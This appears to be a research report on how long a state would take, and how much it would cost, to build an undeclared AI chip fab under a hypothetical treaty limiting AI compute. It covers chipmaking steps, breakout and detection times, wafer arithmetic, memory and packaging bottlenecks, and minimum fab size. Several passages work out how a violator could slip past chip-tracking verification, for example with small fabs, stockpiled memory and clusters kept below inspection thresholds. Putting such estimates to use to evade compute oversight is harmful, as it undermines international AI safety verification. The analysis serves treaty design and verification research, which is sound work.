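# Time, cost and breakout timelines for building a secret AI chip fab

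## What would count as a secret AI chip fab?

A secret AI chip fab is a factory that a state uses to make AI chips without declaring it under an international agreement to limit AI. A fab, or semiconductor fabrication plant, makes computer chips on thin discs of silicon. A small number of fabs make the specialised chips that companies use to train and run large AI systems, and several groups of researchers have proposed that governments agree to limit AI by controlling those chips. Each state would declare its fabs to the other parties and open them to checks, but the other parties would not count the chips made in a secret fab.

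No agreement of this kind is in force, so the rules for judging what counts as a secret fab have to come from drafts. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but this commits them only to talk. A detailed draft appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants a long halt to the most advanced AI development. The draft would ban AI training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared, monitored building. One H100-equivalent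 is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, and sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### Why agreements track chips

AI chips are easier to govern than AI software, which can be copied at almost no cost. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons: large clusters are detectable; hardware, unlike an algorithm, can be withheld from a user; computing power is easy to measure; and a few firms dominate the supply chain. The last reason probably matters most for a treaty. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a handful of factories make virtually all high-end AI chips. About as few suppliers provide the memory and the most advanced chipmaking machines. The supply chain also has little spare capacity. AI company leaders have said, publicly or to the think tank CNAS (2026), that manufacturing capacity is the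 constraint on new computing power.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that chips are a better target for inspectors than data centres, even though the largest data centres are enormous. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many sites, so a violator could use several modest buildings. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and the world already has about 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, most of which do no AI work. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs matter for AI chips, and inspectors who start there can follow each chip to the building where it will run.

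The draft by Scher and colleagues takes this approach. Inspectors would monitor chips from the manufacture of the processor or memory through testing, packaging and installation, and production would stop wherever they could not track it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes much the same in its Plan A. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan would place auditors in chip factories and send all new chips to data centres that both the United States and China can inspect.

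*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that if states track every new chip, they need to hunt for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Plan A also depends on the number of hidden chips not growing. Its designers expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and they can plan around the other 1.5% because that number stays fixed. A fab outside the tracked supply chain would add hidden chips every month, and audits of the declared factories would not reveal them.

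*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found that an inspection system designed around declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. In every known case, the weapons programme became known or ended before it produced a bomb, though Iraq came close.

### How an AI chip is made

Making a chip starts with a design. Engineers decide what the chip should do, use specialised software to turn that description into a physical circuit layout, and test the layout by simulation before manufacturing begins. For a leading AI chip, this takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The designers follow rules that the fab supplies for its own manufacturing process, so a stolen Nvidia layout would be of limited use to a fab with a different process until engineers had reworked it.

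The fab takes in blank wafers, discs of very pure silicon usually 300 mm across, and a set of photomasks, which act as stencils for the circuit. It then builds the circuit up in layers by repeating a short cycle:

1. In deposition, a machine lays a thin film of material over the whole wafer.
2. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist.
3. In lithography, a scanner shines ultraviolet light through the photomask onto the photoresist. Developing the photoresist, much as one develops a photograph, opens gaps in it that match the pattern.
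4. In etching, chemicals or plasma eat away the film where the gaps expose it. The fab then washes off the rest of the photoresist, and the patterned film remains.

The early cycles form the transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Later cycles lay down the metal wiring that connects them. In between, machines implant atoms that change how parts of the silicon conduct electricity, polish the surface flat, clean it and check for defects. IAPS describes hundreds of steps, while the US Semiconductor Industry Association gives more than 1,000 in comments to the government (SIA 2025). The difference may only reflect how finely each source divides the work. Errors accumulate over so many steps, so a fab's output depends heavily on yield, the share of chips that work.

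Finished wafers usually go to another plant, where workers cut each wafer into rectangular chips called dies, test them, package the good ones and test them again under heat and high voltage. For an ordinary chip, the package is mainly a protective case with connections. An AI chip's package must also let the processor exchange data with memory very quickly. Manufacturers therefore stack memory dies on top of one another, run connections vertically through the silicon, and place the stacks right beside the processor. These stacks are called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. The H100 package holds one processor and six HBM stacks. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, joins them using a technique it calls CoWoS.

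A logic fab, which makes processor dies, can't produce AI chips by itself. Its owner also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), advanced packaging and a finished design that suits the fab's process, all of which are hard to get. Koopmanschap and Barten count three HBM producers worldwide (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and find no alternative to TSMC's packaging at comparable scale or yield. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* adds design software, licensed circuit blocks, purified materials and people who know how to run the equipment. LaPedus reports in *Foundryecosystem Report* that Elon Musk's planned Terafab covers logic, memory and packaging together, which gives some idea of the full scope.

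A state could fill some gaps in other ways, such as by stockpiling memory before the agreement took effect. But any cost estimate that covers only the logic fab leaves out part of the project.

### Process nodes, DUV and EUV

Chipmakers sort their manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes and name them in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 3 nm. These names once described a real dimension but are now commercial labels. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of Intel's 22 nm process, in which neighbouring transistor gates are 90 nm apart and the fins that form the transistors are 34 nm high. A smaller number still means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area. Mature nodes are those at 28 nm and above. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's 5 nm process, which Scher and colleagues believe only two or three plants can run.

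The nodes differ mainly in the light used to print the patterns. Deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV) is the older kind, and its most capable scanners use a laser with a wavelength of 193 nm. Extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) uses light of 13.5 nm and can print much finer lines in a single exposure. Fabs can print finer lines with DUV than one exposure allows by printing a layer in several passes, but this adds steps and more chances for error. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes 7 nm AI processors this way.

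The Dutch company ASML makes every EUV machine on the market, so a secret fab that needs EUV must either acquire ASML's machines or develop its own. DUV machines, by contrast, are spread across many fabs in many countries.

### Three routes, and two things that resemble them

A state could use its own factories to make AI chips outside an agreement in three ways, which differ in where the machines come from and whether the building is hidden.

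**A new secret fab with home-made machines** is one where the state builds the factory and also develops the tools inside it. China's work on EUV is an example of such tool development. Semafor, summarising a Reuters investigation, reports that former ASML engineers working under false names built a prototype machine, and that the project aims to produce working chips by 2028. The prototype contains parts from older ASML machines, so it is not entirely home-made. A sensible test is whether the state could keep making the machine after the foreign parts ran out.

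**A state could build a new secret fab with copied or diverted machines.** It would reproduce a foreign design, or take machines that a supplier sold for a permitted use and install them somewhere else. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*, ASML sold most of its immersion DUV systems, the advanced kind of DUV machine, to China in 2024, and export rules barred sales only to particular Chinese firms. Those sales broke no treaty, but they mean that an agreement would begin with many capable machines already in place, and its inspectors would need to know where each one was.

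A state could leave the agreement, or shut the inspectors out, and turn its **declared fabs** to forbidden production. This is breakout in the strict sense. The machines already run and the staff know how to use them, so the state skips most of the work that a new fab requires. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would allow a cap on how many AI chips the parties make each year.

Smuggling differs from running a secret fab because smugglers take finished chips from somebody else's factory. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. That would be around a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because successful smuggling leaves few records. Smuggling on this scale depends on nobody tracking chips after they leave the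 factory, so a treaty that tracked them from the fab onward would make it harder.

A hidden production run inside a monitored fab also does not count as a secret fab. Inspectors would have to work out what happens inside, but they would not have to find the fab first. The nearest real example is a pair of SMIC buildings that share an overhead track for moving wafers. US export rules treat them as separate sites, so one faces restrictions because it makes advanced chips, while the other may import tools for older processes. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, considers them effectively one fab and suspects that the restricted building benefits from its neighbour's tools, although the layout shows only that this is possible.

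### Breakout time and detection time

Each of these projects has a breakout time and a detection time. Breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break out until it holds a militarily or strategically useful stock of AI chips. For a secret fab, this starts with the decision to build and includes construction, obtaining the machines, and the months or years of learning to produce working chips. A useful stock may come long after the first good chip. Detection time is the time from the start of a secret project until another state is confident that the project exists, which would take more than one odd satellite photograph.

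The threat depends on whether the fab can deliver a useful stock of chips before a rival is sure it exists. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, ask that verification give "early" warning, meaning before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a secret fab needs six years to deliver a useful stock. A rival that becomes sure of the fab in year four has two years to act, but if it becomes sure only in year seven, the chips already exist.

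Two years may still be too few, because responding also takes time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading and a following country. It takes the time a secret programme needs to catch up and subtracts the delay before the other side can restart its own work. The same reasoning applies to a fab, where detection time plus response time must be less than breakout time. When a state withdraws openly, detection takes almost no time, which leaves others nearly all of the breakout time to respond.

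Breakout time also changes with circumstances. In the model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a secret programme that starts later catches up faster because it has more computing power, even though the leader's visible advantage is the same. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep both because the chips can do useful work, accepting that this shortens the breakout time. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no covert fab could make frontier AI chips today, but they expect this obstacle to shrink as dangerous systems need less computing power.

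## How many wafers would it take to make enough chips to matter?

A state might need anywhere from a hundred AI chips to more than a million, depending on what it wants them for. It might want to break a treaty's training limit once, hold a certain share of the world's computing power, match the largest existing cluster, or give one project more chips than any rival. Converting a target into a number of wafers is fairly simple arithmetic, so most of the room for disagreement is in the choice of target.

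### A treaty's training limit

The lowest target comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, get approval for them and accept monitoring. Smaller runs would need no permission.

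MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement limits the number of operations used in training. Limits on what an AI system can do would be better, but nobody can measure a system's abilities until it is trained, and by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate the number of operations before a run begins, and inspectors who monitor the chips can check that number. The measure is crude because good data and algorithms can make a small run produce a better model than a large one.

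Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a dangerous system, so MIRI chose a low limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. A training run of that size costs about a million dollars and uses fewer operations than two 2025 models, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>). MIRI doesn't consider even that year's larger frontier models dangerous in the relevant sense. It acknowledges that the limit is still a gamble, because it assumes that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10<sup>24</sup> operations and the algorithms that existed before the agreement.

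It would take just 117 H100s to break this limit in 100 days. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft would leave unmonitored, would need 730 days to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is 11,680 days of work for one chip. The calculation assumes that each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second, roughly half of an H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. With the yield assumed below, 117 chips come from four wafers.

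No state would build a fab to process four wafers, because hiding 117 existing chips would be far easier. MIRI recognises that its limits are hard to enforce, because 1,000 chips performing 10<sup>24</sup> operations are much harder to notice than 100,000 chips performing 10<sup>26</sup>, and inspectors probably couldn't find every 16-chip cluster. It gave this problem little weight when it set the limits. One reader who replied to MIRI on the forum LessWrong thought the problem should count for much more. The reader pointed out that if 10<sup>20</sup> operations were enough for superintelligence, one H100 could perform them in 27 hours, and no agreement could prevent that.

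How much a secret fab matters depends on how many chips it adds to those a state could hide anyway. Epoch AI's analysis *Largest AI Data Center* counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents (H100e) sold worldwide through 2025. Plan A estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, which would be about 300,000 H100e of that stock. A secret fab would add little to this hidden stock if it made 10,000 chips, but could double it if it made several hundred thousand.

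### Better algorithms lower a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number falls threefold each year, and MIRI believes that recent progress has been faster. If the number falls threefold each year, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations when the agreement begins needs about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> a year later. After a little more than four years it needs only 10<sup>22</sup>, and the draft no longer requires anyone to declare the run.

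Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters to keep the same level of assurance. The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one chip after three. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the required operations by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

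For this reason the draft also bans research into better training methods. The historical rate of improvement comes from a period when researchers could publish freely and had plenty of chips for experiments, so an effective ban should slow progress. But if that rate continued, a capability that needed 500,000 H100e at the start would need fewer than 20,000 three years later, and the fab would have to process about 600 wafers instead of 16,000.

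Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a state needs only if it is aiming at a fixed capability. If it is trying to keep up with a rival that has the same algorithms, both sides benefit and the state still needs as many chips as before.

### Shares, clusters and concentrated projects

A state that wants to compete would naturally aim for a share of world computing power, but the total is growing very quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than all companies had sold through 2025. A stock of 500,000 H100e, which was 2.5% of the world total at the start of 2026, will therefore be about 1% by the end of the year.

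Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, regardless of their share of all chips. That seems right while an agreement holds, since declared chips would be limited to permitted work and a secret cluster would have no large training runs to compete with. The share would matter more if the agreement collapsed and the other side could again use all its chips without restrictions.

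The largest clusters give a more concrete target. In late November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, had 1,475,000 H100e. Its estimates were 1,019,000 for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and between 769,000 and 818,000 for each of the next three sites. Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. It also says that an operator may divide a site among many jobs, so a site's size is an upper bound on the chips available there for one training run.

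The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to about 490,000 by February 2026, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million for the beginning of 2028. If a secret fab took several years to build, its output would be far behind the largest sites by the time it delivered chips, unless the agreement had stopped their growth. China's sites are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, which is about the world record of August 2024.

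National totals can also mislead, because many companies share a country's chips and use them for different things. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but they rent much of it to customers. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculated that if the United States pooled its existing computing power in one project, that project would have four to five times as much as the largest current one.

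A secret project would concentrate its computing power from the start. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, one of the best-supplied developers, had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. A state with 500,000 H100e in one project would have had between a fifth and a half as much, and would not need to use any of it to serve customers. But it could not immediately put all its chips into one giant training run because, as Berg and Ho note, developers must first do smaller experiments and trial runs, which take time however many chips are available.

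Berg and Ho also estimated that an all-out American project could assemble about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027 if it spent about as large a share of national income as the Apollo programme did. No secret fab would come close to that, but the figure shows how much computing power a rival could assemble if it discovered the fab and decided to race.

For a secret fab, 100,000 to 500,000 H100e seems the most useful range to examine. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would have been the world's largest in 2024. One of 500,000 would be a third the size of the largest in late 2026, and close to the size of the covert project considered in the scenario *AI 2040*. A state that wanted to match Colossus 2 would need about 1.5 million H100e.

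### From chips to wafers

The number of dies that fit on a wafer depends on the wafer's diameter, *d*, and the area of each die, *A*:

N ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the area of a die. This overcounts, because dies are rectangular and those that cross the wafer's round edge are useless. The second term, the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die, subtracts roughly the number lost at the edge.

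An H100 has a processor die of 814 mm², and modern fabs use wafers 300 mm across. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The wafer has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 86.8 dies if none were lost.
2. The edge costs about 23.4 dies, which leaves 63.
3. If half of those 63 end up in working chips, each wafer yields 31.5 chips.
4. For 100,000 chips, the fab needs about 3,200 wafers. For 500,000 it needs about 16,000, or 1,300 a month for a year.

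The formula slightly overestimates the number of dies per wafer. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 mm of a wafer is unusable, which would reduce the count from 63 to about 60 and raise the number of wafers needed by 5%. The assumption that half the dies are usable affects the number of wafers far more.

| Target | H100e | Processor wafers | Wafers per month for a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days | 117 | 4 | Less than 1 |
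| One run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 100 days | 11,700 | 370 | 31 |
| Largest cluster in September 2024 | 100,000 | 3,200 | 260 |
| 1% of computing power sold through 2025 | 202,000 | 6,400 | 530 |
| Roughly the largest cluster in February 2026 | 500,000 | 16,000 | 1,300 |
| Colossus 2 in November 2026 | 1,475,000 | 47,000 | 3,900 |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 27,000,000 | 860,000 | 71,000 |

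A large commercial fab processes far more wafers than most of these targets require. Epoch AI calculates from TSMC's revenue and estimated wafer prices that TSMC shipped 576,000 wafers of its 5 nm family in the last quarter of 2025, or 192,000 a month. If two or three plants split that output equally, each produced between 64,000 and 96,000 a month. The plants surely differ in size, so this is only a rough guide to one plant's capacity.

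By that guide, 1,300 wafers a month is about 2% of a large plant's output. Such a plant, at its normal rate, could produce the 16,000 wafers in about a week and the 47,000 for a copy of Colossus 2 in two or three weeks. Those figures leave out the time each wafer spends inside the fab and assume the plant already works well. Still, a secret fab that is tiny by commercial standards could produce enough chips to matter.

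### Die size, yield and chip performance

The estimate of 16,000 wafers for 500,000 H100e assumes the H100's design and a yield that an established manufacturer would consider poor. Epoch AI puts typical yields for advanced processes at 50% to 85%. Packaging ruins another 1% to 5% of chips even when the technique is mature, and each failed package also wastes the good processor inside it.

If 80% of the dies became working chips, the state would need 9,900 wafers. At 20% it would need 40,000, and at 5% about 160,000, or 13,000 a month. A new fab's yield may stay low for a long time while its engineers find the causes of defects, so the state can't assume a commercial yield.

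Designers can make a poor process more productive by using smaller dies, because each defect then spoils less silicon. If defects fall at random, the share of good dies declines exponentially as die area increases, so a fab with 50% good dies at 814 mm² would have about 71% good dies at 400 mm².

About 143 of these smaller dies fit on a wafer, and 102 of them would work. If a designer could join two of them to match one H100, each wafer would supply 51 chips rather than 31.5, and 500,000 chips would take about 9,800 wafers. The advantage is larger in a fab with more defects. If defects cut the large die's yield to 9%, the state would need about 91,000 wafers for the large design and 23,000 for the small one.

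Huawei appears to have followed this reasoning. Its Ascend 910C used two processor dies of about 665 mm² each, many of them reportedly from TSMC. For the Ascend 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei used smaller dies of about 400 mm². Epoch AI considers yield the likely reason. The drawback of using several smaller dies is that the packaging plant has to join them and the chip loses some time and power moving data between them.

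More powerful chips also reduce the number of wafers needed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists 58,300 of Nvidia's B300 chips as 147,000 H100e, so each B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s. A B300 has two processor dies, each close to the largest size a scanner can print, so each die provides about 25% more computing power than an H100's. If half the dies were usable, 500,000 H100e would take about 13,000 wafers of B300s.

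The same correction applies to Colossus 2, which Epoch AI believes contains B200 and B300 chips (*Colossus 2*). If it had only B300s, its 1,475,000 H100e would be about 585,000 chips, which would take about 38,000 wafers rather than the 47,000 in the table.

A weaker chip design requires more wafers. According to Epoch AI, the Ascend 950 has about half the arithmetic performance of an H100, so a state would need a million of them to get 500,000 H100e. At the same 50% yield, that would take 28,000 wafers. Real performance would probably be lower still, because Huawei's software uses its chips less efficiently than Nvidia's does.

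Together, these changes could move the estimate by more than a factor of ten, mostly because of yield. A state with a good design and an experienced workforce might need fewer than 10,000 wafers to make 500,000 H100e, while one with a new and troubled process might need well over 100,000.

### The memory takes more wafers than the processors

The dies stacked in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) are DRAM, the same general kind of memory ordinary computers use. An H100 contains much more memory silicon than processor silicon, although stacking makes this hard to see.

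Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory in five working stacks of 16 GB. Each stack has eight DRAM dies, so one H100 needs 40. Epoch AI takes 11 × 11 mm as the standard footprint of a stack. If the memory dies are about that size, the dies-per-wafer formula gives roughly 520 on a 300 mm wafer. This estimate ignores the base die that each stack also has.

To make 500,000 H100s, the state needs 20 million DRAM dies. If half of the dies on each wafer end up in working stacks, it must process about 77,000 DRAM wafers, or 6,400 a month for a year. That is nearly five times the number of processor wafers. For 100,000 H100s, it needs about 15,000 DRAM wafers in total.

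A newer cluster would need a similar amount of memory. A B300 has 288 GB in eight stacks, or 96 dies if each die holds 3 GB. A copy of Colossus 2 built from B300s would need 56 million dies. At the same yield, that would take about 216,000 DRAM wafers, or 18,000 a month for a year. The cluster's processors would take only about 3,200 wafers a month.

The 50% yield is an assumption here too, and a new producer could do much worse. One bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good, 92% of eight-layer stacks work. If the chance is 95%, only 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks work.

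China's experience shows how hard it is to produce HBM in quantity. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch AI. SemiAnalysis projects 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The memory for 500,000 H100s would have taken more than all of CXMT's HBM output at the end of 2025, but about a fifth of its projected output a year later.

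CXMT already has plenty of wafers. Epoch AI estimates that HBM will use 9% of the company's DRAM wafer capacity in 2026, which implies a total capacity of more than 300,000 wafers a month. The hard part is making suitable dies, stacking them and connecting them reliably. A state that already has large memory fabs could supply a secret project with wafers fairly easily and still fail to turn enough of them into HBM.

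Memory has limited Huawei's output more than processor production has. Epoch AI expects the company to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Even that output depends on foreign stockpiles, smuggled HBM and less capable memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

The world market is also much tighter for memory than for processors. Epoch AI found that in 2025 the four largest AI chip designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM by value and more than 90% of its most advanced packaging capacity, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers. A country with leading-edge processor fabs could make room for AI chips by making fewer phone and computer chips. It could not free up much HBM the same way, because AI chips already use nearly all of it.

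Packaging takes fewer wafers than memory does. TSMC's technique mounts the processor and memory on a larger piece of silicon called an interposer, which the packaging plant cuts from a wafer. An H100's processor and six memory positions cover about 1,540 mm², so about 29 packages fit on each wafer. At a packaging yield of 97%, 500,000 chips need about 18,000 packaging wafers, or 1,500 a month for a year. That is about 2% of TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025, which was 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. For a state without access to TSMC, the obstacle is learning the technique.

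A state could avoid much of the memory problem by stockpiling before an agreement begins. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before US export controls took effect in December 2024. By comparison, 500,000 H100s need only 2.5 million stacks. Much of the Chinese stockpile was older-generation memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used up its share during 2026, but the stockpile shows that buyers can collect enough for a large project while sales are still legal. Memory therefore limits a secret fab more if it must keep producing for years than if it needs to make only a single batch of chips.

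The state could also use ordinary memory. Huawei's Ascend 950PR probably does this, and the company reportedly plans to ship 750,000 of them in 2026. The chip moves 1.6 terabytes a second to and from its memory, compared with 4 terabytes for the version with HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR to process the user's input to a model, which needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little data from memory. The processor would spend more of its time waiting for data on work that reads memory constantly, such as generating an answer word by word.

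## How small and how cheap could a secret fab be?

A secret fab could start about 2,000 wafers a month, a few per cent of what a large commercial plant handles, and make several hundred thousand H100e a year if its yield were decent. No company would build such a fab, because each wafer would cost far too much. The extra cost matters much less to a government that can't buy AI chips at any price. A rough estimate of the total cost of a 7 nm fab this size, including memory, packaging and secrecy, is $12 billion to $16 billion.

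### Why companies build large fabs

Most of a fab's costs are fixed. The owner pays for the building and machines however many wafers they process, so the cost per wafer falls as output rises. The Memory Guy's *Why are NAND Flash Fabs so Huge?*, an article about factories that make memory for phones and solid-state drives, attributes about half the cost of processing a wafer to capital depreciation.

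The machines also work at different speeds, which leaves some of them idle. The Memory Guy explains this with an imaginary factory that paints wafers. A sander handles three wafers an hour, a painter two and a dryer seven. A factory with one of each can finish only two wafers an hour because the painter is the slowest machine, so the sander is idle a third of the time and the dryer more than two thirds. To keep every machine busy, the owner needs 14 sanders, 21 painters and 6 dryers, which together finish 42 wafers an hour. This larger factory needs about one machine for each wafer it finishes per hour, compared with one and a half in the small factory.

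A real fab has far more kinds of machine, and wafers pass through many of them repeatedly. Scotten Jones of the consultancy IC Knowledge modelled how fab size affects the cost of making NAND flash wafers. In his model, a wafer costs 1% more in a fab that starts 250,000 wafers a month than in one that starts a million. It costs 5% more at 70,000 starts a month and 50% more at 8,000. The figures would differ for processors, which need a different mix of machines.

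The Chip Insider (2008), an industry newsletter, doubted that simple economies of scale explained why companies were building fabs with more than 80,000 wafer starts a month. It thought the reasons were mostly managerial. In a very large fab, a broken machine or an urgent order causes less disruption, engineers solve yield problems sooner, and the company needs fewer fab managers. Both explanations are probably right, since a company in a price war benefits from a 5% saving as well as from a fab that runs smoothly.

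A fab's minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which the cost per unit comes close to its lowest level. For NAND flash, this is around 70,000 wafers a month on Jones's figures. A secret fab has to reach only its minimum viable scale, the smallest output at which it can do its job. For a state that wants a few hundred thousand AI chips, this is much lower than the minimum efficient scale.

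### At least one machine of every type

A fab has a minimum viable scale because it needs at least one machine for each kind of job, such as etching, however few wafers it processes.

Researchers who study fab scheduling have built model factories that show how many kinds of machine a fab uses. One, from the American industry consortium SEMATECH, makes a single product in 364 steps. According to *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023), it has 275 machines in 103 groups, with every machine in a group doing the same job. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) gives a newer model, SMT2020, 1,314 machines and up to 583 steps per product. *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025) lists 105 groups for SMT2020, so it has nearly five times as many machines as the SEMATECH model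 but only two more kinds.

This makes it possible to estimate how far a fab can shrink. If one machine in group *i* can handle *c<sub>i</sub>* wafers a month, a fab that starts *W* wafers a month needs this many machines in total:

N(W) = Σ ⌈W / c<sub>i</sub>⌉

The brackets mean that each group's number is rounded up to a whole machine. If every machine in the full-size SMT2020 fab is busy, a fab with a tenth of its output would need between 132 and 225 machines, depending on how its 1,314 machines are divided among the groups, and a fab with a fiftieth would need between 105 and 129. Cutting output from a tenth to a fiftieth therefore saves few machines, perhaps no more than a few dozen. The fab with a fiftieth of the output needs four to five times as many machines per wafer as the full-size one.

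A real fab would need somewhat more than 105 machines. The study that counts the groups also used data from a real fab with more than 1,000 machines, where some machines could not perform every operation assigned to their group. An owner would also want two of any machine that is slow or fragile. For a small fab, 150 to 200 machines seems a reasonable guess.

Koopmanschap and Barten think a covert fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because of its complexity and size. Size looks like the weaker reason. A plant with 200 machines is a substantial factory, but a state could build one. Getting 200 machines of the right kinds and making them work together is much harder.

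### How many wafers can one scanner print?

Lithography is a good place to check these numbers, since scanners are expensive and every wafer passes through them dozens of times. A scanner's monthly capacity is its speed multiplied by its working hours, divided by the number of exposures each wafer needs. Take a speed of 200 wafers an hour, 70% uptime and 60 exposures per wafer:

1. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so the scanner works for 504 of them.
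2. At 200 wafers an hour, it makes 100,800 exposures.
3. At 60 exposures per wafer, that is enough for 1,680 finished wafers.

All three inputs are assumptions. The speed is cautious, since ASML advertises 275 wafers an hour or more for its immersion DUV scanners. Published models give some support for the uptime. In Minifab, a five-machine model from Intel, planned maintenance takes 75 minutes a day on two machines and four hours a day on two others, or 5% and 17% of the time. Those machines aren't scanners, but an uptime of 70% would leave room for that much maintenance and a good deal of unplanned downtime. The number of exposures depends on the process. A 7 nm process that prints its finest layers in several passes needs more than a 28 nm one.

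With 275 wafers an hour and 85% uptime, the same scanner could supply about 2,800 wafers a month. If it processed only 150 an hour, ran half the time and needed 80 exposures per wafer, it could supply fewer than 700. In most plausible cases, though, its output stays within a factor of about two of 1,700 wafers a month.

Making 500,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) in a year would take about 1,300 wafers a month with the H100's design and a 50% yield, or about 2,300 with a weaker chip like Huawei's Ascend 950. Such a project would therefore need about one or two scanners' worth of capacity.

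The H100's own process also uses EUV, which adds another machine that the fab must buy whole. If an EUV scanner printed 160 wafers an hour at 70% uptime, and each wafer needed 15 EUV exposures, one scanner could supply about 5,400 wafers a month. A fab that started 1,700 wafers a month would leave the scanner, its most expensive machine, idle about two thirds of the time.

### One breakdown in a line with no spares

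A lithography machine has thousands of sensors and actuators and tens of thousands of parts, so failures are not uncommon, as *Photolithography Control System* (2024) explains. Software can recover from some of them, and field engineers have to fix the rest. A fab with only one scanner can't print anything during a repair, so it loses half a month's output if the repair takes two weeks, whereas a fab with 20 scanners loses only 5% of its printing capacity while one is down.

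The same problem affects every machine that has no duplicate. If a line had 105 such machines and each worked 99% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 35% of the time (0.99<sup>105</sup>). The line would lose less than 65% of its output, though, because wafers can wait in front of a broken machine. Most machines in a small fab also have plenty of spare capacity, which makes the fab expensive but lets it catch up after short stoppages.

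Long stoppages are worse because some wafers spoil if the next step comes too late, and a machine that was already running at full capacity can't make up for lost weeks. A secret fab would also struggle to bring in the manufacturer's engineers, so its repairs would take longer than a commercial fab's.

The obvious remedy is to buy duplicates of the machines that are slowest or fail most often. The Memory Guy prices an immersion scanner at $50 million, which is small compared with the cost of the fab. On the assumptions above, two scanners could print up to 3,360 wafers a month. If one failed in a fab that started 2,000 wafers a month, the other could sustain 84% of production.

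### Small fabs in the real world

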